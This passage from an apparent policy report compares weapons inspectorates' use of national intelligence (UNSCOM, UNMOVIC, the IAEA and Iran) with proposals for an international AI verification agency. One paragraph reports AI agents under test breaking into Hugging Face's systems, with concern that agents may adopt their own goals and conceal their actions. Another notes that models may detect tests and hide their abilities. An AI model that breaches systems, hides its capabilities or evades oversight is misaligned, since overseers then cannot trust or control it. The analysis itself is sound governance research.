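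The second operation depended on borrowed equipment and the technicians who came with it, so it could have happened even if UNSCOM had refused every tip from Washington. Intelligence sharing made such an operation easier to hide, because American equipment and specialists were already a normal sight in UNSCOM's offices.

The dates give some reason to doubt that spying cost UNSCOM its access to Iraq. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, months before newspapers reported the spying. It had complained of spying earlier, though, and had at one point barred American inspectors. Its officers may also have guessed that somebody was listening, since they used code words on the radio. But Iraq had another strong motive, because it believed the inspections were prolonging economic sanctions indefinitely.

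The disclosures did more to prevent UNSCOM from returning. Russia called for its abolition, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it. Even here the spying was only part of the cause, because Russia, France and China already wanted the sanctions lifted. De Messieres, reporting on a forum at the Washington Institute, a US research group, attributes UNSCOM's weakness to shaky political support. But the disclosures gave governments that had tired of the inspections a respectable reason to oppose them.

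UNSCOM and its successor, UNMOVIC, had no inspectors in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002. UNMOVIC later concluded that Iraq had resumed banned missile work in their absence.

### One-way traffic

In March 1999 a United Nations panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim proposed a remedy. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so its proposals partly reflected the inspectors' own view of what had gone wrong. The panel wrote that the relationship with suppliers of intelligence "should be one-way only", though staff might need to talk to suppliers to clarify what they had sent. It wanted the UN to employ inspectors directly where possible. It also asked for strict rules on storing and handling intelligence, to encourage governments to share more.

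The Security Council then created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and put Hans Blix in charge. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix set out his rules and said he was following his earlier practice at the IAEA. The table compares the two commissions.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly seconded and paid by governments | On UN contracts |
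| Who received intelligence | Several groups, in Blix's impression | One specialist, with Blix free to see everything |
| What suppliers received | Inspectors' accounts, through Gateway | In principle, nothing |
| Stopover on the way to Iraq | Bahrain, with briefings at an American base | Cyprus |
| Inspection and analysis | Largely the same staff | Separate divisions |

Blix said he would dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. UNMOVIC would look for banned weapons, not for Saddam or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns. It could tell governments what kind of information it needed, but it would not trade its findings for it.

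These rules were mainly about secrecy, and they gave UNMOVIC less control over its agenda than the phrase "one-way" suggests. A government that supplied intelligence could decide whether UNMOVIC might use it to plan an inspection or question an Iraqi official. Blix considered this necessary to protect sources, and it probably was. But it also let a government steer inspectors by limiting how they used its intelligence, in addition to choosing what to send.

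The Institute for Science and International Security called it short-sighted to stop inspectors from passing any information back to governments. If inspectors told a government that its tip was wrong, the government could reassess its source and send better information. If they reported which foreign machines they had found, exporting countries could trace the sales and prosecute smugglers. The institute credited such exchanges with many of the best inspections of the 1990s, and distinguished them from using inspectors to collect intelligence outside their mandate. The Congressional Research Service (2003) also warned that the new rules on intelligence and recruitment might hinder inspections.

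If an inspector tells a government whether a suspected laboratory is in a certain building, the government learns something about its source, but it may also learn which building to bomb. UNMOVIC could have confirmed or rejected a tip without describing the site, which would have kept some of the benefit at less risk. It seems to have done something like this anyway, since Blix later said that his staff had probably told suppliers of tips whether they had found anything, and that he thought this reasonable.

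A rule for UNMOVIC's staff also could not restrain a foreign intelligence service. Blix told The Guardian he suspected that someone had bugged his UN office and his New York home before the invasion of Iraq (MacAskill, *Blix*). He had a UN team sweep both, and he discussed anything sensitive in the street or at a restaurant. He expected Iraq to spy on him but was disgusted at the idea that the United States might.

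### Iran shuts the door

On 12 June 2025, after receiving the Secretariat's assessment of Iran's undeclared sites, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June by striking nuclear sites. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The law took effect on 2 July and requires the Supreme National Security Council to approve any inspection.

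On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, and nuclear sites again came under attack. In June Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, denied that a new memorandum would let inspectors into them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian IAEA interactions to continue, Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesperson says*. On 7 September Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board that more than a year earlier the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, including some enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. He also said that the agency could not carry out its safeguards duties at the affected plants, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports.

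The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that month. At a Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi called access "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By mid-November inspectors had still not entered any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

Tehran has offered several explanations, not all of them about intelligence. It said that the agency had caused its own credibility crisis by not responding to the attacks, according to *Iran* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The next day it said that normal inspections were "irrational" and unworkable while aggression continued, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Esmaeil Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, said that Grossi had turned the agency into a link between technical reporting and war,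 according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД Ирана рассказали, во что Гросси превратил МАГАТЭ* (2026).

In November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made a more specific accusation. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had in effect become one of Iran's enemies and was "relaying information on to them", according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Anadolu's *İran* reports that Eslami called this an abuse of an international organisation's authority. Neither news agency's report mentions a document that Grossi passed on or a person who received it.

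Prensa Latina reported that the IAEA did not immediately respond to Eslami. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) describes a confidential report that the agency sent to members on 13 November. In it, the agency said it was ready to resume work in Iran at short notice, encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, and called its lack of information a proliferation concern that needed urgent correction. These statements address access but do not rebut the charge against Grossi.

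Iran has a better-founded complaint about leaks. Two days after that report, Baghaei protested that the agency's reports kept reaching Western media before their official release, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). The Associated Press had seen the November report on the day the agency circulated it. Such a leak embarrasses the agency, but it doesn't show that agency staff give secrets to intelligence services, because any member state that received the report could have leaked it.

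Iran also wrote to the agency about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran asked that nobody disclose, misuse or exploit the agency's information. The worry was reasonable whether or not one accepts Eslami's accusation, because inspectors are among the few foreigners who may know the inside of an Iranian nuclear plant.

### How much of this the intelligence caused

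If the IAEA had refused the archive that Israel offered it in 2018, it would probably not have sampled the undeclared sites, and the Board might not have found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025. Without that finding, Israel would have lacked a useful justification for its attack. It could still have attacked, because it also feared Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which the agency had measured through its own inspections. Those strikes would have given Iran the same reasons to close the damaged plants. This suggests that the intelligence helped justify the war but probably did not cause it.

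The length of the interruptions supports the same conclusion. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two places connected with the archive for several months, but after the bombing it kept them out of the affected plants for at least 17 months. In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites.

But Iran had restricted inspections well before the bombing. The Jerusalem Post dates significant limits to 2021 and mentions a workshop at Karaj. Grossi complained that November that Iran was still blocking access to it, despite an agreement in September. The 2025 attacks therefore do not explain all the restrictions, though the earlier ones also followed violence. Iran's parliament had ordered cuts in inspections in December 2020, days after assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the reputed head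 of the AMAD Plan. It tied the cuts to sanctions, which the United States had restored after leaving the nuclear deal.

Iran may also want to hide its uranium. If inspectors found the surviving stock, other governments would know how much was left and perhaps where it was. Their uncertainty could help Iran bargain, or build a bomb if it chose to. But Iran would also have reason to keep the location secret if it only feared another air raid, and outsiders cannot easily tell which motive it has.

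Iran did let inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. Bushehr burns low-enriched Russian fuel and contains little that an attacker or a rival would need to discover, so the visit fits both a fear of another raid and a wish to hide more sensitive material. It fits less well with the idea that Iran has kept inspectors out mainly because the agency accepts foreign intelligence. If Iran regarded every inspector as an enemy spy, it would have had reason to keep them out of Bushehr too.

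The bombing therefore seems to be the main cause of the loss of access, and it also strengthened Iran's existing interest in concealment. The intelligence contributed more to the other losses. It gave Israel a say in what the agency investigated, and it made Eslami's accusation easier to believe, because people know the agency deals with the services concerned. But Eslami accuses Grossi of passing on Iran's own information, and the agency would have collected plenty of that through ordinary inspections even if it had never read a foreign document.

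### The price of refusing

An inspectorate that refused intelligence could still damage its reputation by missing a violation. The IAEA missed Iraq's weapons programme before 1991 without having been warned of it. Such a failure would be much harder to defend if the agency had turned away a warning.

UNSCOM came close to a similar embarrassment over germ weapons, which Iraq denied having developed. Israel gave the inspectors documents that helped force an Iraqi official's admission in 1995, according to *Israeli Intelligence Helped U.N. Obtain Iraqi Confession* (1998), in which the Jewish news agency JTA summarises an investigation by The New York Times. JTA adds that without the documents UNSCOM might have had to clear Iraq. UNSCOM's biologists had made discoveries of their own by 1994, but the documents made the denial much harder to maintain.

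People who followed the inspections disagree about how much the inspectors depended on such help. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) held that their success had always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of leads. But Blix later said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that UNSCOM had hardly ever found anything truly concealed, and that Iraq had declared most of the weapons, or the sites, that inspectors dealt with.

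Both may be right about different things. An inspector with a good document can confront an official who is lying and get a new declaration, and the weapons then count as declared even though intelligence revealed them. Blix's remark is still a useful check on suppliers who claim inspectors would be helpless without them. It applies less to a state that admits nothing and has not just lost a war.

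If the agency refuses a government's intelligence, that government may also act on it alone. After Israel bombed the building at Dair Alzour, ElBaradei could complain that nobody had told the agency first. He could hardly have done so if the agency had a policy of refusing such information.

Accepting intelligence can even make an inspectorate more independent, if it is willing to report that the intelligence was wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq, UNMOVIC told other governments that the tips about Iraqi sites were not leading to weapons, which it could report only because it had accepted the tips.

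## What proposals for an international AI agency say about national intelligence

No international body could yet do for AI what UNMOVIC did in Iraq. Governments have created two new AI bodies since August 2025, and Britain wants the G20 to agree on AI safeguards in 2027, but as far as outsiders can tell, none of these arrangements includes a power to inspect. AI inspectorates have only been proposed, and the proposals differ on what part national intelligence should play.

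### The bodies that exist

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence, in August 2025. In July 2026 the panel released a preliminary report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

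A UN body can therefore already give a public judgement on a specific AI incident. The IAEA's Secretariat does this for nuclear programmes, and can also send inspectors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such panels need both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and that they decline if they lose that balance. Receiving secret files from a few member states would probably make the balance harder to keep.

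China's organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is newer. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders, and gives its aims as promoting cooperation and making sure AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The reported aims do not include checking on members, and governments have not agreed on any limits for WAICO to check. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). If WAICO did acquire inspectors, some governments might believe them more readily than they would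 a body led by Washington.

Britain's plan is less advanced. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, September 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The safety checks are the closest of these to inspection, but an independent check on a company's model need not involve a foreign inspector. The government is putting the international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law (Business Quarter,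 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The draft treaty that covers intelligence in the most detail also starts with those two countries.

### Where the information would come from

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted that treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their agreement would ban the largest training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. They accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

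Three other proposals are useful for comparison. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compare methods of verification rather than design an agency, so the table's last two columns are blank for their paper. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, starts from the 2025 draft and asks how anyone could check its limits on research.

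| Proposal | Who collects | Who receives | Who decides on an inspection | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | National intelligence services, whistleblowers, on-site monitors | A technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China | The United States and China, by consensus | The technical body's head in some cases; any state that uses force |
| Baker and colleagues | National intelligence services, as one of six methods | The state that collected it, if it works alone | – | – |
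| Belfield | Auditors, remote monitoring, companies' own reports | The agency | The agency, in states that allow audits | National institutes, for the results of model tests |
| Scher | National intelligence services, whistleblowers, interviewers | A "verification authority" of open design | Possibly an international judge | Left open |

Belfield proposes a registry that would track each advanced AI chip from the factory to the data centre, with auditors checking some of the chips at random. States that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the chips. Random audits don't require tips, so no government could steer them by deciding what to report. Belfield's description of the agency accordingly gives national intelligence no role. But the IAEA's early safeguards also relied on declared stocks, and they missed Iraq's programme. A registry would help auditors detect missing chips,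 but only if those chips had been registered, so a country could still make chips for itself in secret.

Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Allies already share a lot of intelligence, so they would have less need for a special channel, and China would have little reason to believe the agency's conclusions.

The other three proposals do rely on intelligence, mainly to find undeclared projects. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification for agreements on the use of thousands of AI chips. Three involve hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence has precedents and that a state may be able to gather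 it without anyone's cooperation. But they also say that it is more adversarial, that its effectiveness is unclear, and that it is "harder for third parties to verify".

That last drawback is why a state might want an international body to examine its evidence. Such a review would matter most in the early years of an agreement, because the hardware methods still need a lot of development, while the three methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

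Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms and similarly concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects. Scher leaves open the design of the body that would receive the intelligence, treating it as a political rather than a technical question. The 2025 draft does specify a design, but it would discourage many governments from sharing what they know.

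### Everything goes to Washington and Beijing

Under the 2025 draft, a Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring. Every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips, 16 of which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared facility where monitors could check its use. To detect anything states did not declare, the body's Information Consolidation division would receive intelligence from members' services.

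The draft directs members to use their satellites, signals collection and cyber capabilities to check on one another. Members may not interfere with this collection or deliberately hide anything from it. Scher and colleagues chose not to give the agency spies of its own, partly because that would be unprecedented and partly because governments afraid of superintelligence would be watching for it anyway. They cite the IAEA's use of intelligence on Iran and North Korea as a precedent.

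Whistleblowers could report to the technical body too. Members would have to protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Their reports would give the agency information that no government had selected for it. The IAEA had little information of this kind about the Iranian warhead.

Scher and colleagues write that the division must be secure enough to assure intelligence services that sharing poses minimal risk to their methods. This is very difficult because another clause of the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", without filtering or withholding anything.

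If Japan had an agent inside a secret Chinese data centre and gave the agent's report to the division, the division would have to give it to China. Japan would do better to tell Washington privately, or to say nothing. The United States would have the same problem with its intelligence about China, and China with its intelligence about the United States. Unlike Iran, which complained for years that it could not study the file against it, China could study everything in the division's file. For that reason, no prudent intelligence service would put anything sensitive in it.

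A Chinese engineer who reported the site would also be in danger. Article X of the draft allows anonymous reports and lets the technical body reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but it does not settle whether this protection overrides the two founders' right to see everything. Even an anonymous report could identify its author if it contained details that only a few people could have known.

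Intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the supplier's permission. Elsewhere in their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing such practices to protect secrets that come out during checks on researchers. Applying the same condition to tips would be a partial remedy, since it would let Japan use the channel. But China and the United States would then know that the technical body might be holding an accusation they could not see. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on verification based on their own analysis, which is why the draft gives them everything.

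Other members would have a different complaint, because the United States and China would receive monitoring data and inspection results from every member's data centres. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve medium-sized training runs in person, anywhere in the coalition. They would interview researchers and could place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft would thus require by treaty the return flow of information to governments that a UN panel wanted to end after UNSCOM. Members would at least have agreed to this openly, but they would have no equal right to see American and Chinese data.

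The arrangement makes more sense if the technical body is mainly meant to reassure two rivals. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which left verification to the parties. Each side had to convince only itself, so neither needed a neutral organisation to make its accusations believable. A neutral judgement is valuable when other governments have to act on the accusation, for instance by imposing sanctions on one of the founders.

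### Two members, two vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. It would approve inspections of suspected sites, rule on violations, and appoint the technical body's head. Either member could also veto the technical body's decisions. The articles on voting, inspections and disputes don't bar a council member from voting on a case against itself.

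If American satellites detected unexplained heat from an undeclared building in western China, under the draft the United States would first notify China, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could request a challenge inspection, but the inspection would need China's vote, as would a finding that China had violated the agreement. If China made a similar accusation about an undeclared American site, an inspection or finding would need the United States' vote.

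The founders would still see much of each other's declared facilities through routine monitoring. The veto matters most at undeclared sites, which inspectors are also least likely to find without intelligence.

A third country would have no vote on whether an inspection took place there. Once the United States and China agreed to one, the country would have 24 hours to grant access, and during that time officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The country and the state that requested the visit would both have to approve the inspection team, and the country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

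Either founder could also block an inspection to protect a friendly state. The channel would therefore work mainly against states that neither the United States nor China wanted to shield. Scher and colleagues say most frontier AI development is centred in those two countries, so the channel would be weakest against the countries whose violations would probably matter most.

The case for the veto is that neither country would join without it, which may well be right. American officials would be unlikely to open an intelligence agency's data centre because of a Chinese tip, and Chinese officials would feel the same about theirs. An agreement with a weak channel might also be better than no agreement, since the routine monitoring would continue.

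Another article in Scher and colleagues' agreement lets any member act on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, so restraining a founder does not depend on the council. The member should normally try sanctions and similar measures first, but may use cyber sabotage or military force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues list the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 among their precedents. Governments have a strong reason to accept inspections if they might be bombed for refusing.

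If it refused anyway, the accuser would have to make its case in its own name. The draft requires a state that takes such action to publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it is targeting. The state need not publish its proof, but other governments would surely ask for some before they accepted an attack on a nuclear-armed power, so the accuser would face the disclosure dilemma again. The council would review the action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the council could block a finding against itself.

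The technical body might release information to the public instead, since its head is allowed to do so if that could reduce the chance of human extinction. But that power appears in an article about testing AI models, and either founder could try to veto its use.

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or define it as a procedural violation. But a veto on the draft's council would be a lawful vote rather than a breach, and it would be weak evidence of guilt if both founders routinely kept inspectors away from military sites.

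### How other treaties decide

Scher and colleagues modelled the inspections in their AI draft on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changed the voting rule so that a single objection can stop an inspection. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

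| Arrangement | What an inspection of a suspected site requires | Can the accused state block it by its own vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI agreement | Consent of every council member | Yes, if it sits on the council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A request, unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it | No |
| Nuclear test ban, not yet in force | Approval by at least 30 of 51 council members | No |
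| IAEA special inspection | The state's agreement, or a Board decision that access is essential | No |

Under any of these rules, a state can still physically keep inspectors out, as North Korea did in 1993, but a vote to inspect puts the burden on that state to justify its refusal. Scher and colleagues liken their council to the IAEA's Board, but the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 even though China voted against. The draft's rule would have given China a veto and prevented that finding.

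One weakness of the chemical rule is that nobody has tested it. Scher points out that states have no right to refuse a challenge inspection under the convention, but that no state has ever requested one. The United States and China accepted the principle for chemical weapons by joining the convention, but they might not accept it for data centres, which can hold military secrets and valuable commercial ones on the same machines.

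The chemical rule also would not work in a council of two, because if the accused state could not vote, the accuser would decide alone. The draft allows the council to grow, but every new member would get a veto, which would make inspections harder to approve. To borrow the rule, the founders would have to admit many more members and give up the requirement for consensus.

Scher (2026) also mentions an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, who would approve search warrants. A judge could examine secret evidence in private, so the government supplying it would have to trust one person and a small staff instead of a council that might include the accused. The host could try to insist on a sympathetic judge, but if it had to choose in advance, it could not know which accusations the judge would later hear. Scher gives the idea only a sentence and does not explain what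 would happen if a country rejected every candidate.

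## Whether an AI agency could check a tip and stay independent

A judge's warrant or a council's vote helps only if inspectors reach the site while there is still evidence to find. A hypothetical case shows roughly how much time they would have. Its technical figures are published, but its judgements about how an inspection would go are analysis rather than findings, because no AI agency has ever carried one out.

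### Ten thousand chips

Suppose a state tells an international AI agency that a rival is running 10,000 undeclared H100-class chips in a converted warehouse. The state offers a spy's report and satellite pictures as evidence. The agency enforces the limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which forbids training runs of more than 10^24 operations and unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s.

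An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, but chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data. At half that rate, the 10,000 chips would perform about 4.9 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the limit in about 2.3 days. A permitted cluster of 16 would need about four years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years, because they assume a less precise number format in which the chips run twice as fast. On that assumption, the 10,000 chips would need little more than a day.

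The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets a timetable for inspecting a suspected site at short notice. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive in the country, and then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. If it used all of that time, inspectors could enter five days after the warning, when the chips might have passed the limit twice over. The inspectors could stay for 84 hours, and the accused state would see a draft of their final report within another 20 days. The draft AI treaty requires access within 24 hours of the council's decision, but it first gives the accused state five days to explain itself. The accused state may also hold a veto on the council.

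Inspectors therefore could not be counted on to stop a training run. How much this matters depends on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training. The lowest ceiling is 10^24 operations, and the others are 10^25 or 10^27. The same chips would need 23 days to reach 10^25 and more than six years to reach 10^27, which would leave plenty of time for an inspection. But a ceiling high enough to give inspectors time may be too high to be safe, and it becomes less safe as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year.

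The chips are easier to detect than the run. The draft treaty forbids more than 16 of them outside a declared facility, whatever their use, so inspectors who found 10,000 would not have to prove that a run took place. At eight chips to a server, it would be hard for the owner to remove all 1,250 servers in five days without anyone noticing.

Somebody could, however, carry a finished model past inspectors on a drive in a coat pocket. The chemical rules give the accused state 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but inspectors may not search people or private cars on their way out. The draft AI treaty closes this gap by allowing searches of people who leave.

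### What inspectors could test

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. The agency could look for this equipment in satellite pictures without anyone's permission. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searches such pictures for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The invented warehouse is right at that threshold, which they acknowledge rests on a single analysis.

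Other businesses also use this much power around the clock. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and the United States alone has 137 cryptocurrency mines, many of them far larger than the warehouse. The measurements are also rough. Epoch AI, a research group that maps large AI sites, estimates a site's power from the size of its chillers and cooling towers, as described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. According to TechSpot, the estimate can be off by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. An error of that size would hardly matter here, because 5,000 and 10,000 chips would both break a limit of 16.

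Deliberate concealment would matter much more. A state might hide the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so an agency that saw no cooling towers could not announce that the tip was false.

Meter readings from the electricity company could help establish when the load began and whether it continued day and night. They would be much less useful for working out what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that classifying a chip's work from its power use would be difficult when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors.

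Sales records have a similar weakness until inspectors get inside. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain untraced, enough for a hundred warehouses like this one. Once inside, inspectors could read the serial numbers off the machines and ask the manufacturer who had bought them and when. This would not work if the accused state had made the chips itself.

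Inspectors would also want to question the staff. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors this right, and suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. An engineer from a secret state project is unlikely to say much with a government official in the room. Still, inspectors who questioned people separately might get conflicting accounts of when the machines arrived.

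The logs on site would be the best evidence of what the chips had done. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its jobs and shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden run. In the invented case, the forbidden run needs about 560,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). If the warehouse had been running for 30 days, its owner would have to account for 7.2 million chip-hours, and a gap of 8 per cent would be enough to hide the run.

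To check the register, inspectors could repeat some of the jobs on a computer that both sides trusted and compare the results. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have yet to work out how to detect code and data designed to fool this check. The method is also better suited to declared sites, where inspectors can install meters and agree on a register in advance, than to secret sites, where they would get only the logs the owner had chosen to keep.

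The rules for chemical weapons inspections would have to change before an AI agency could use them. They let the accused state cover equipment, log off computers and switch off data displays to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take a sample, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves.

The table sorts the claims such a tip might contain. The last column is a judgement and assumes that inspectors gain access.

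| Claim | Best evidence | Who holds it | Could the agency test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building uses about 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment, meter readings | Satellite firms, electricity company | Yes |
| It holds 10,000 advanced chips | The machines and their serial numbers | Site owner, chip maker | Yes, unless someone has moved them |
| The chips have run for a month | Meter readings, staff accounts | Electricity company, staff | Probably |
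| They trained a model beyond the limit | Job logs, saved copies of the model | Site owner, its customers | Only if the records survive |
| The model is dangerous | The model itself | Developer | In part |
| Its developers found a better algorithm | Code, notes | A few researchers | Rarely |
| The state wants a military advantage | Orders, plans | Government | Hardly ever |

### What the agency would take on trust

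Suppose the accuser adds that the rival's new model can do the work of a leading AI researcher. To test this, the agency would need the model, and Scher and Thiergart note that it would first have to confirm it had the right one. The accused state could hand over a weaker model. Models are also getting better at detecting when they are being tested, and Scher writes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Scher therefore treats a test result only as a reason to investigate further.

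A high score would be easier to trust than a low one, though. If the model did a researcher's work in front of the inspectors, they would know that it could, even if they did not know where its developers had trained it. If it failed, they could not be sure whether it was unable to do the work or was hiding its ability.

A claim about algorithms could be even harder to check, because there may be no site to inspect. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft treaty would let anyone own 16 without being monitored. Researchers often need bigger experiments to learn whether an idea works in a large model, and those would be easier to detect. But a state that stole or bought a proven method could skip them.

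Counting 10,000 chips doesn't show their purpose, since they might be running an existing chatbot or forecasting the weather. Under the draft treaty, the agency doesn't have to prove what the owner intended. If someone carries out unauthorised AI development beyond the training limits, members "shall" assume that the aim is superintelligence. Intent matters as little under safeguards law, but the draft's assumption has graver consequences because the aim of building superintelligence also entitles a member to use force. If the agency counted the chips itself but relied on the accuser's documents for the size of the training run, those documents could provide the legal grounds for an attack.

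Uranium particles that lasted for years gave nuclear inspectors a second chance at Turquzabad and in Syria, but data are much easier to destroy. A data centre's owner can encrypt its disks and make them unreadable within seconds by deleting the key, so the first hour of a 12-hour warning would be enough. Blank disks next to 10,000 busy chips would look suspicious, but inspectors could not tell what the disks had held.

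Data are in one way better evidence than uranium, because people can copy them. An engineer may have taken a log home, or the model may turn up in use somewhere. But anyone who knows the system well could forge a convincing log, so a copy from an unnamed source would raise the same doubts as the Iranian laptop documents. Scher mentions one remedy, a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code that auditors could check later, which would make tampering after an entry is signed much easier to detect. But like the test-ban network's sensors, the ledger would have to be running before the violation, and nobody would install one at a secret site.

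### Evidence in the hands of competitors

Private companies hold much of the information the agency would need. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it. Contracts between AI developers and the companies that rent out computing power would reveal more, but the agency could see them only if its members passed laws requiring the companies to disclose them.

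The companies are also concentrated on the American side of the rivalry with China. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and that only the American firm Micron and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make the high-speed memory they need. If the United States accused China, the sales records supporting the accusation would probably come from companies in the United States or friendly countries. Even if the records were accurate, China could reasonably ask who had checked them, and the agency would need more than the seller's word to answer.

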